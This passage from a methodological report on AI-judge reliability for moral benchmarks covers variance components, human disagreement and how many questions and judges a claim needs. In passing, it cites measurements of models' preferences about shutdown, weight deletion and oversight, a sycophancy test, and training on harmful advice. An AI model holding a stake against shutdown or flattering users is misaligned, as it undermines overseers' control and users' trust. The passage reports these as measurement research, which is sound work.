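Choi and colleagues interpret a marginal reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model lacks the basic ability to judge. Zhu objects that marginal reliability, like KR-20, depends on how much the answers differ in quality. If the answers are all about equally good, even an excellent judge will have low marginal reliability.

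The study's own results support the objection. All seven judges scored between 0.34 and 0.53 on whether a conversation was understandable, but mostly reached 0.7 or more on the other four criteria for the same conversations. It seems unlikely that all seven could recognize an engaging conversation but not an understandable one. Perhaps nearly all the conversations were understandable, or the yes-or-no scale for this criterion was too coarse. The 0.7 threshold is a poor test of whether a particular judge is fit for use, but it is still useful for comparing judges on identical answers, because the spread of the answers is then the same for each judge.

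These rewordings were also deliberately small. Choi and colleagues regard a full rewrite of the instructions as a new measuring instrument that needs its own test. A benchmark builder who wants to know whether "shows concern for the animal" and "takes the animal's interests into account" produce the same compassion scores would have to test that separately. Zhu warns that three wordings are too few to estimate precisely how much scores vary with wording.

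### Agreement on traits such as deference and caution

The studies so far concern science facts and writing quality. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) examined traits closer to those on a moral benchmark. The models described their own behaviour by rating statements such as "I state things plainly without qualifying language." Their answers grouped into five traits: responsiveness to the user, deference, guardedness (caution and readiness to refuse), boldness and verbosity.

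The models also answered 20 ordinary requests five times each, for 2,500 answers. Three AI judges from different companies rated these answers for the same traits, but none rated its own company's models. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the answers. The table shows the questionnaire's internal consistency and the intraclass correlations for ratings of single answers.

| Trait | Internal consistency of questionnaire | Between AI judges | Between people | Between people and AI judges |
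|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardedness | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Verbosity | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Responsiveness | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Boldness | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Deference | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

The questionnaire's consistency ranged from 0.93 to 0.97, but it did not indicate how well raters agreed about the models' behaviour. Deference had the highest consistency and the lowest agreement between people and judges. The questionnaire scores also correlated only 0.09 on average with people's ratings of the models, much as Jung and colleagues found for sexism and racism. Llama 4 Maverick's own answers placed it as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it as far more guarded.

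AI judges appear to agree with each other more than people do, and the real gap is larger than the one in the table. The figures for AI judges describe a single judge, while those for people describe the average of two or more raters, and single human ratings would agree less.

Some of the disagreement between people and judges is therefore noise in the human ratings. The highest correlation to expect between two noisy measures is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For guardedness, that limit is about √(0.43 × 0.93), or 0.63, where 0.93 is the estimated reliability of the three judges together. The observed correlation was 0.60, so the judges matched people about as well as the human ratings allowed. For deference, the limit is about 0.34 and the observed correlation was 0.14. The judges seem to interpret deference differently from people and from one another. Contreras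 suggests that deference depends on unstated norms of conversation.

For a benchmark that ranks models, it matters more that judges agree with people about each model's average rating than about single answers. When Contreras averaged the ratings for each model, the correlation between people and judges rose to 0.78 for guardedness and 0.38 for deference, and the other three traits fell between 0.53 and 0.62. These results are encouraging for ranking models, but less so for using a judge's verdicts on individual answers to find out what a model did wrong.

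AI judges' ratings can correlate highly with people's even when the two groups respond to different things. The judges' verbosity ratings correlated at 0.87 with the number of words in a model's answers, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. People seem to have cared more about whether the extra words were needed.

Another risk of checking one AI measure against another is that the two may agree with each other but not with people. For responsiveness, the models' descriptions of themselves correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. A builder who relied on the judges would have concluded that the questionnaire worked. The difference persisted after controlling for length and formatting, but it is only just significant (p = 0.04) and would not remain so after correcting for testing five traits. It is therefore a reason for caution but does not establish a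 bias.

### Accuracy on moral criteria

*MoReBench* directly tests a judge on moral material. Its main judge, GPT-oss-120b, reached a macro-F1 of 76.29% against human experts on the group of answers where it did worst. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for passes and fails, so a judge can't do well by passing everything.

The experts did not always agree either. Two of them independently graded answers to 100 scenarios, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.75. If about half the criteria were met, that kappa implies that they disagreed on one verdict in eight, and scoring one expert against the other would give a macro-F1 of about 87%. By that standard, the judge was noticeably but not drastically less accurate than an expert.

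Judge errors affect a benchmark's scores in a predictable way if they are equally common for every model:

observed gap = true gap × (1 − false-pass rate − false-fail rate)

If two models truly met 60% and 90% of the criteria, Zhu's lenient judge would score them at 64% and 91%. This raises the worse model's score more and shrinks the gap from 30 points to 27. A judge that got 24% of both passes and fails wrong, which is roughly what a macro-F1 of 76% implies when half the criteria are met, would shrink a 10-point gap to about 5. If the noise in the scores stayed the same, a benchmark would then need nearly four times as many questions to detect the gap. If the judge made more errors on some models than on others, adding questions would not correct the resulting bias.

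A judge's accuracy can also differ between parts of the same benchmark. In *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (2026), researchers trained a small judge to reproduce GPT-5's verdicts. It matched them on 87.07% of the main *MoReBench* criteria but only 69.21% of those in the section on ethical theories, where models must reason as, for example, a Kantian or a utilitarian would. A builder who had checked the judge only on everyday dilemmas would have overestimated how well it matched GPT-5 on ethical theories. The comparison doesn't show whether GPT-5's own verdicts were right.

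Judges do far better when they only have to report what an answer says. In Huang's study of yes-no bias, judges recorded which of two actions a model had chosen, and the kappa between judges from two companies was 0.985. Changing the order of the options, giving them neutral labels and repeating the task reversed none of the recorded choices. The judges thus did well on three of the four properties, and Huang's own check of difficult cases supported the choices they recorded.

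The subject matter was just as moral as *MoReBench*'s, so moral content alone does not make judges unreliable. The difficulty comes from asking them to evaluate an answer rather than report what it contains. Benchmark builders can replace some evaluative criteria with reporting ones, for example by asking whether an answer suggests a less harmful alternative instead of whether it shows enough compassion. Reporting criteria can miss differences in quality, because an answer can suggest an alternative in a dismissive or perfunctory way. But builders can base most of the score on them and treat the evaluative criteria, where judges disagree more, with greater caution.

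### People as the standard

Researchers usually measure AI judges against human raters, although human raters often agree with one another less than AI judges do. Anand compared the two on SummEval, a set of news summaries, and found that AI judges ranked systems more consistently than experts or crowd workers did. Rankings from two AI judges were about as repeatable as rankings from three experts.

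The AI judges' ranking could be repeatable without matching the experts' ranking. Reliability rose from 0.711 with ten articles and one judge to 0.959 with 50 articles and nine judges. Over the same range, agreement with the experts' ranking rose only from 0.596 to 0.710 on Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. This means the share of pairs of systems that the judges and experts put in the same order rose from about 80% to 86%. Most of this gain came from the first increases in articles and judges, and the last few added nothing.

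The judges were especially poor at finding the best systems. They recovered the experts' top three 23% to 32% of the time, compared with 18.8% for chance, and larger designs did not help. At a reliability of 0.959, almost no random error remains, so the remaining disagreement must come from what the judges reward or from errors in the experts' ranking. SummEval provides no way to separate these causes, and judges might do better or worse on a compassion benchmark.

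Classroom teaching is a rare case in which AI judges can be checked against an outside standard. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim had 16 AI models rate transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons on seven aspects of teaching. Trained experts had already rated the same lessons, and the researchers also had estimates of how much each teacher's pupils had learned. The models agreed with one another much more than with the experts. Their ratings of different aspects were also more strongly correlated than the experts' were, another instance of the halo effect, as though the models were applying one general idea of good teaching.

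Ratings from models that agreed more with the experts did not match pupils' progress any better, and often matched it less well. Combining the models made the results worse, whether by requiring a unanimous verdict or by giving more weight to models that did well on tests of teaching knowledge. The choice of model and prompt reliably explained only 15% of the variation in error, so swapping judges would have helped little. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the experts watched videos of the lessons and the models had only transcripts. Estimates of pupils' progress are also noisy. Still, the study is a clear example of judges agreeing with one another for reasons unrelated to what their ratings are meant to predict.

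Compassion has no objective measure like a pupil's test results, so human labels usually have to serve as the standard. The reliability of those labels varies widely. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) lists kappas between human raters from 0.09 to 0.94 across public datasets, and cautions against treating one rater, or even a panel of three or five, as the truth. The two *MoReBench* experts had a kappa of 0.75. If half the criteria were met and the experts' errors were independent, each expert would be wrong about 7% of the time, and a perfect judge scored against one of them would appear only 93% accurate.

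### Disagreement about morals

That calculation assumes that each criterion has a correct verdict and that an expert who departs from it has made a mistake. This is true of some criteria, such as whether an answer mentions pain relief for a sick dog. If two people disagree about that, one of them has misread the answer. But if they disagree about whether the answer was too quick to recommend putting the dog down, both may have read it carefully and may weigh suffering and life differently. Averaging their verdicts, or taking a majority vote, would treat a moral disagreement as measurement error.

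Asking raters the same question twice can help separate noise from stable disagreement. If a rater changes their verdict a month later for no reason they can give, the change is noise. If raters repeat their verdicts and still differ from one another, the disagreement is stable, and more careful rating will not remove it. In generalizability theory, stable disagreement is part of the interaction between rater and answer, and noise is part of the residual. Contreras's raters scored each answer only once, so the low agreement on deference could come from either.

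Two people may disagree consistently because they understand "unwarranted certainty" differently, not because their values differ, and a clearer definition might settle the matter. It makes sense to clarify the criterion and have people rate again before treating any remaining disagreement as a difference in values.

*MoReBench* tries to avoid the problem by grading a model's reasoning rather than its conclusion, because several conclusions may be defensible. But people can still disagree about which considerations matter. When Zhu and Lazar revised the experts' criteria, models' scores rose substantially, although the answers and the judge stayed the same. A judge could match the experts' verdicts perfectly under either version, so its accuracy doesn't show which version is right.

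Most of the 53 philosophers who wrote the *MoReBench* criteria came from Western countries, and Scale Labs lists comparisons across cultures as future work. A second expert reviewed each set of criteria to limit individual bias, but two people from similar backgrounds may not notice an assumption they share.

Builders can respond by setting a fixed standard or by reporting the disagreement. A developer who wants a pass mark can state whose judgment it represents, such as that of a named panel applying published criteria. This treats the raters as a fixed facet, so disagreement outside the panel doesn't affect the claim. Measuring compassion as people in general understand it is harder. If 12 of 20 people would pass an answer, recording 60% instead of a simple pass preserves the views of the other eight and lets a builder check whether an AI judge predicts that share. Choi and colleagues note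 that a single figure for agreement with people can hide how divided those people were.

### More answers or more raters for each answer

Ranking models generally doesn't require several raters for each answer, although recording how people disagree does. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) compared two ways of allocating a fixed number of human ratings and found that system rankings were consistently more stable when each document was rated once than when half as many documents were each rated twice.

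The reason is the same as for preferring new questions to paraphrases. Even with one rating per answer, the benchmark can spread the answers over many people, just as it can rotate AI judges, so that no one person's preferences dominate.

*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) arrives at much larger numbers of raters. It simulated human evaluations using existing ratings, and allowed for raters who carry their habits from one item to the next. Allowing for these habits raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 on one measure of error for DICES, a set of safety ratings of chatbot conversations. On a set of toxicity ratings, it rose from 9 to 20 when separate groups of raters worked on separate batches. Like an AI judge's preferences, these habits don't average out as more items are added, so ignoring them makes a small group of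 raters look better than it is.

Whether an answer needs closer to 1 rater or 100 depends on what the ratings are for. If people are evenly split on an answer, the share who pass it has a standard error of 35 percentage points with 2 raters, 17 with 9, 11 with 20 and 5 with 100. Two experts are enough to catch a careless judge, but too few to show whether a criterion divides the public evenly or four to one. Few benchmark builders could afford 100 raters for every answer, but they could collect that many for a few dozen answers on the most contested criteria and use one rating each for the rest.

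## How many questions and judges a given claim needs

A D study can show how many questions and judges a benchmark needs, but it requires variance components for models, questions and judges. No moral disposition benchmark appears to have published a full set. For GYROval, Didenko and colleagues report only the error from the choice of scenarios. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) estimates variance components for AI models' preferences about matters such as being shut down, but it uses no judges.

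### A worked D study

The example below uses Anand's results for MT-Bench, in which nine judges scored answers to general chatbot requests from 0 to 5. It illustrates the method, and a moral benchmark would have different components. Anand published the components for model (0.044), model×question (0.286) and model×question×judge (0.267). The single-judge ceiling of 0.600 implies a model×judge component of 0.029, and the reliability of 0.463 with 30 questions and one judge implies a residual of about 0.10. This gives

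relative error variance = 0.286/n_q + 0.029/n_j + 0.267/(n_q·n_j) + 0.10/(n_q·n_j·n_r)

With 26 questions, one judge and one run, the four terms are 0.011, 0.029, 0.010 and 0.004, which sum to 0.054. The reliability is 0.044/(0.044 + 0.054), or 0.45, and the minimum detectable difference is 1.96·√(2 × 0.054), or 0.64 points. The table shows the same calculation for the approximate sizes of a small dimension, an average dimension, the original ANIMA and the expanded ANIMA.

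| Questions | Reliability, one judge and one run | Minimum detectable difference (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.65 |
| 7 | 0.26 | 0.97 |
| 26 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| 115 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

At 26 questions, the judge's preferences for particular models already cause more than half of the error, so using more than four times as many questions raises the reliability by only 0.11. The next table covers the same 26 questions with different scoring.

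| Scoring of each answer | Scoring calls per model | Reliability | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, by one judge | 26 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| 30 times, by the same judge | 780 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Once each, by two judges | 52 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Once each, by five judges | 130 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| By an unlimited number of judges | – | 0.80 | 0.29 |

Adding a second judge improves reliability far more than having the first judge score the answers 29 more times. But having only 26 questions also limits reliability. However many judges score the answers, the model×question term stays at 0.011, so reliability can't exceed 0.80.

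Asking the question again improves reliability more than scoring the same answer again. Anand's repeats rescored one answer, so the model×question and three-way terms include chance variation in that answer. If half of each term came from the particular answer, thirty new answers, each scored once by the same judge, would give a reliability of 0.52. This is higher than 0.47 but still lower than the reliability of two judges with one answer per question.

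### The best split of a fixed budget

Suppose a builder can afford a fixed number of scoring calls per model and scores each answer once per judge. The three-way and residual terms depend only on the total number of calls, so the split affects only the other two. Their sum is smallest when

n_q / n_j = σ²(model×question) / σ²(model×judge)

For MT-Bench this ratio is about ten questions per judge, which closely matches the splits that Anand found by comparing designs.

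| Calls per model | Questions | Judges | Reliability | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 30 | 4 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| 360 | 60 | 6 | 0.81 | 0.29 |
| 1,080 | 108 | 10 | 0.88 | 0.21 |

The best design never has a judge score the same question twice, because rescoring reduces only the residual, while adding a question or judge reduces the residual and other terms. Having nine judges score 86 questions takes 774 calls and gives a reliability of 0.86. Scoring 26 questions thirty times each takes slightly more calls and gives a reliability of only 0.47.

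The best ratio of questions to judges depends on the questions. Judges disagreed more about particular systems on the set that Anand selected to distinguish between systems, and the best split of 360 calls for that set was 36 questions and 10 judges.

The best split between questions and judges also depends on how much of the budget each question uses. Several judges can score the same answer, so adding a judge requires only more scoring, while adding a question also requires a new answer. If producing one answer uses as much of the budget as five scorings, the best use of the same 360-call budget is about 30 questions and seven judges. Handwritten questions shift the balance further towards judges, although a builder writes them only once and can reuse them for every model tested later.

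### Which errors count for which claim

All these figures are for comparing models with one another. Other claims involve other errors.

| Claim | Errors that count | Errors that cancel |
|---|---|---|
| One model scores higher than another | Model×question, model×judge, three-way, residual | Question difficulty, judges' overall leniency |
| Training changed a model, according to the same judge | Variation in the change from question to question, luck in the answers, scoring noise | Question difficulty, leniency, most of the judge's liking for the model |
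| A model meets a fixed standard | All of them | None |
| One model scores higher on a dimension | The same as for any comparison of models, but divided by the number of questions on that dimension | Question difficulty, judges' overall leniency |

### Ranking models

Telling very different systems apart takes little data. The average scores of Anand's systems on MT-Bench spanned 1.09 points. One judge and 26 questions can detect a difference of 0.64 points, which is enough to tell the best system from the worst. Ranking the whole group with a reliability of 0.80 takes about 60 questions and six judges.

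The same design is less reliable for current frontier models. Among ten of them, real differences between models fell to 2.8% of the variance on MT-Bench and 1.9% on Anand's selected questions, although they remained at 15.7% on Arena-Hard. If the errors on MT-Bench stayed the same size, the variance between models would fall from 0.044 to about 0.027. Reliability would then be 0.33 with one judge and 26 questions, and 0.72 with six judges and 60 questions. It would still be 0.82 with ten judges and 108 questions, the largest design in the budget table.

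Even that design would not reliably rank systems with adjacent scores. Adjacent systems in Anand's top ten differed by only 0.010 to 0.013 points on average. By the formulas above, detecting a gap of 0.013 would take about 26,000 questions and 2,600 judges. A benchmark of similar models should therefore group the models it cannot distinguish instead of ranking them in a strict order.

The detectable differences Anand measured with one judge and one run are a rough guide to what is typical. The last column shows the difference at 30 questions divided by the spread between systems, because scores cover more of the scale on some question sets than on others.

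| Question set | With 30 questions | With the benchmark's usual number | Relative to the spread between systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.58 | 0.41 (805 questions) | 2.31 |
| MT-Bench | 0.63 | 0.54 (80 questions) | 2.67 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.71 | 0.61 (500 questions) | 1.57 |
| Selected questions | 1.24 | 1.24 (30 questions) | 1.77 |

The selected questions have the largest detectable difference in points but the second smallest relative to the spread. A threshold in points is therefore useful for judging gaps on one benchmark but misleading for comparing benchmarks.

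### Published improvements

Anand also checked whether published improvements are large enough to detect. Of 227 papers that compared systems with an AI judge, 157 gave a usable headline improvement. Anand could convert 60 of these improvements to the 0–5 scale, and their median was 0.28 points, smaller than every threshold in the table. Seventeen were on MT-Bench, with a median of 0.17, and all 17 were below the threshold of 0.54. Another 53 papers reported win rates. Their median improvement was 7 percentage points, and 37 of the 53 improvements were below the threshold for pairwise scoring with one judge.

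The MT-Bench result is the strongest, because the improvements and the threshold are for the same questions. Most of the other pointwise improvements come from benchmarks that Anand did not measure, and Anand treats the share below the thresholds, 60% to 73%, as an upper bound.

Even the MT-Bench threshold is strict for some claims. It counts the judge's preferences for particular models as error, which is right for a claim that one system is better but not for a claim that one named judge scores it higher. Removing those preferences (the model×judge term) lowers the threshold with 80 questions from 0.54 to about 0.25. The median improvement of 0.17 is still too small, but some of the 17 may exceed the lower threshold. Comparisons between a model and a modified version of itself may also have less noise than comparisons between Anand's systems. An improvement below the threshold can still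 be real, but the data can't distinguish it from error.

Readers often lack the information to check a paper's claims. Only about 20% of the 227 papers stated whether the researchers had run the evaluation more than once, and only 46% reported any uncertainty.

### Detecting a change after training

A developer who tests a model before and after training can use the same questions and judge both times. Question difficulty and the judge's leniency then cancel out of the difference between the two scores. So does most of the judge's bias toward the model's style, unless training changes that style. Closely related models also tend to do well and badly on the same questions, so much of the remaining noise comes from random variation in their answers.

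On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half the problems must differ by 11 points to be told apart if the analysis ignores that both faced the same problems (Wang, 2025, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*). Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and so does averaging many answers to each problem. Doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4 points. In one training experiment, the error from the choice of problems was about a sixth of the error from randomness in the answers, so averaging 36 answers per problem would cut the total error to about a quarter of what it is with one answer.

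Repeating a short question set is therefore much more useful here than for ranking unrelated models, as long as each repeat collects a new answer. All of Wang's data come from tasks with right and wrong answers, so the builders of a moral benchmark would have to check that this result also holds for their benchmark.

Kaplan studied changes in disposition directly, by training two small models on harmful medical advice. Kaplan's smallest detectable change is stricter than the minimum detectable difference used so far, because it requires an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size. It equals 2.8 standard errors instead of 1.96, so detecting a change of the same size takes about twice as many questions.

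With the 30 questions about self-interest, Kaplan could detect a change as small as about 3 points in Qwen3.5-9B when the model reasoned before answering. In that condition, the model gave the desired answer about 95% of the time, so its score varied little by chance. For Qwen3.5-9B without reasoning and for Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest detectable change was between 6.5 and 11 points, and detecting a 5-point change would take 50 to 140 questions.

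More questions would not have made up for testing Qwen in a setting that hid the change. After training on data in which three-quarters of the advice was harmful, its score fell by 30 points with reasoning off but by a statistically undetectable 1.2 points with reasoning on. Looking only at the overall score can also hide a change. In a preliminary run, two of the seven dimensions shifted clearly, but the overall score did not change. Kaplan wrote new questions for those two dimensions before measuring them again, which avoids mistaking a chance result for a real one.

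Kaplan also ran a null test, which any developer can copy. Every version of a model answered all the questions twice, and the two sets of answers should differ only by chance. On self-interest, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero for 2 of 40 versions, about as many as chance would produce. But scores for the unmodified model varied by up to 3 points between servers, so a developer should test the old and new versions in the same session. A null test might have exposed the unexplained 23-point shift between Seawell and colleagues' two MORU runs.

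A claim that a training method makes models more compassionate needs more than one trained model. Training involves chance, so the training run is another facet. Asking more questions cannot show what a second run would have produced. Kaplan repeated three of the training runs with different random starting points and got results that agreed within their margins of error.

### Meeting a fixed standard

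When a developer claims that a model scores at least 80, question difficulty and judge leniency also count as error. Anand's figures for MT-Bench imply that these two effects and the question×judge interaction have a combined variance of about 0.25, but they don't show how much each contributes. With 26 questions and one judge, the 95% margin around a score would be ±0.49 points if all of this variance came from question difficulty, and ±1.08 points if it all came from judge leniency. With 115 questions and five judges, the margins would be ±0.21 and ±0.48 points.

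A panel's leniency has to be measured against gold labels, because adding questions can't correct it. Adding more and more wordings and repeats also helps little. Messing projected that on AILuminate, running every combination of five wordings, three judges and eight repeats would cost 120 times as much as the original design, but reduce the error by only 5% more than using three wordings and three judges without repeats.

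Changing the question format can also move a model across a pass mark. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. On a test of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, models scored 19.6 points better on the open-ended version. The two versions used different scoring methods, so the gap may not reflect a change in behaviour. Anyone setting a pass mark therefore needs to specify the format and the scoring method.

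Some standards concern rare failures, such as helping a user torment an animal. If a model passes all n independent questions, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. Passing all of 26 questions is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to 11%, and passing all of 115 is compatible with a rate of up to 2.6%. Showing that a model fails less than 1% of the time requires about 300 questions without a failure, and a judge able to detect a failure if one occurred.

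### Reporting a dimension

Adding judges can raise reliability only so far when a dimension has few questions. In the MT-Bench example, seven questions have a reliability of 0.26 with one judge, 0.44 with five and 0.52 with an unlimited number. With five judges, a dimension needs about 28 questions to reach a reliability of 0.70 and about 70 questions to reach 0.80.

Hung's results suggest that the number of questions and judges needed can differ widely between dimensions. Hung asked eight models about 15 outcomes, including shutdown, the loss of memory between conversations and human oversight, and measured each preference with five instruments. Two used choices between pairs of options, two increased the downside of an option until the model gave it up, and one asked directly how much of one outcome was worth another.

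Only five models gave enough usable answers for the main analysis. The reliability of a model's ranking of the 15 outcomes was 0.348 with five instruments and five repeats. Doubling the repeats to ten would raise it to 0.378, while doubling the instruments instead would raise it to 0.516. Reaching 0.80 would take about 38 instruments.

The coefficients for individual outcomes ranged from 0.894 for human oversight to zero for four outcomes, including the deletion of a model's weights and the ability to leave a distressing conversation. With only five models, each figure is very uncertain, and the highest of the 15 may be partly due to luck. But a single average would clearly have hidden how much the outcomes differ.

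The estimate of 38 instruments should also be treated with caution. The two pairwise instruments correlated at 0.99, but one of them correlated at −0.29 with one of the cost-based instruments. The instruments may be measuring different things, in which case an average over 38 of them would be reliable but have no clear meaning. A builder who finds that two formats disagree this much should first find out why.

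### Running a pilot

Borrowed variance components are only a starting point, so a builder should run a small crossed pilot before fixing the size of a benchmark. In a reasonable pilot, ten models might each answer 30 questions and four judges might each score every answer twice, for 2,400 scorings. The builder could also collect a second answer from each model to ten of the questions and have each judge score it once. This adds 400 scorings and separates random variation in a model's answers to the same question from other model×question variation.

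The models should resemble those the benchmark will compare, and the judges should come from several companies. Messing recommends starting with a broad set of plausible judges and repeating the analysis without each one in turn. On AILuminate, the judge-related share of the variance was 73% with all three judges and between 68% and 83% with any one removed, so the large share did not depend on a single judge.

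Scoring an answer twice with the same instructions doesn't show how their wording affects the score. Zhu proposes having the judge score the same answers under three wordings. In 200 simulations with 210 answers, this design recovered the wording component correctly on average. A benchmark builder can do this for part of the pilot.

Before calculating anything, the builder has to check that each repeat is a new response and not a stored copy. The stored responses that Anand discovered made the residual look like zero. In the worked example, the residual variance of 0.10 would have moved into the three-way term. If a service also stores the tested model's answers, the repeats don't show the random variation in those answers either, and the standard error across repeats becomes too small.

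Word-for-word identical explanations are a warning sign when a judge's output should vary, but identical scores alone are not, because a judge can easily give the same answer a 4 twice. Anand found the stored copies because the study logged an identifier for every response, and some identifiers repeated.

Missing data can distort a pilot as well. Some of Anand's judges returned empty responses when their output limit was too low, so the panel lost a judge without any error message. In Hung's study, Claude refused 18.4% of the requests and gave the same answer to every scored exchange-rate question, so the main analysis excluded it. A builder should report such losses for each model, because a ranking of the models that gave usable answers may not apply to the others.

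The components then follow from an analysis of variance, the method that Stanford AIMS Lab describes for the simpler case of models and questions. It calculates a mean square (MS) for each effect, which measures how much the averages for that effect vary. Each mean square also contains noise from the interactions above it, so the formulas subtract that noise:

| Component | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Residual | MS(residual) |
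| Model×question×judge | [MS(model×question×judge) − MS(residual)] / n_r |
| Model×judge | [MS(model×judge) − MS(model×question×judge)] / (n_q·n_r) |
| Model×question | [MS(model×question) − MS(model×question×judge)] / (n_j·n_r) |
| Model | [MS(model) − MS(model×question) − MS(model×judge) + MS(model×question×judge)] / (n_q·n_j·n_r) |

These formulas require a score in every cell of the main design, so the extra answers need a separate analysis. An estimate can also come out below zero, in which case the component may still be present, but the data can't distinguish it from noise.

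The model component is usually the least certain, because the number of models limits how precisely it can be estimated, however many questions each model answers. Even if each model's average were known exactly, the 95% interval for the variance between models would run from 0.36 to 8.3 times the estimate with five models, from 0.47 to 3.3 times with ten, and from 0.68 to 1.6 times with 42.

Gringras's study had this limit. It scored 60,112 answers, but only five models had complete data across four safety benchmarks and four ways of running the models. The generalizability coefficient was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879, so the combined safety score could be anywhere from almost useless to very reliable. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave coefficients from 0 to 0.58.

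The error components are easier to estimate. With ten models and four judges, the corresponding interval for the model×judge component runs from about 0.6 to 1.9 times the estimate, though noise from the limited number of questions widens it somewhat. With two judges, it would be as wide as the interval for the model component. A builder with few models can therefore use the minimum detectable difference to choose the number of questions and judges, first deciding how large a gap in compassion would matter to the people using the scores, then adding questions and judges until the benchmark can detect it.
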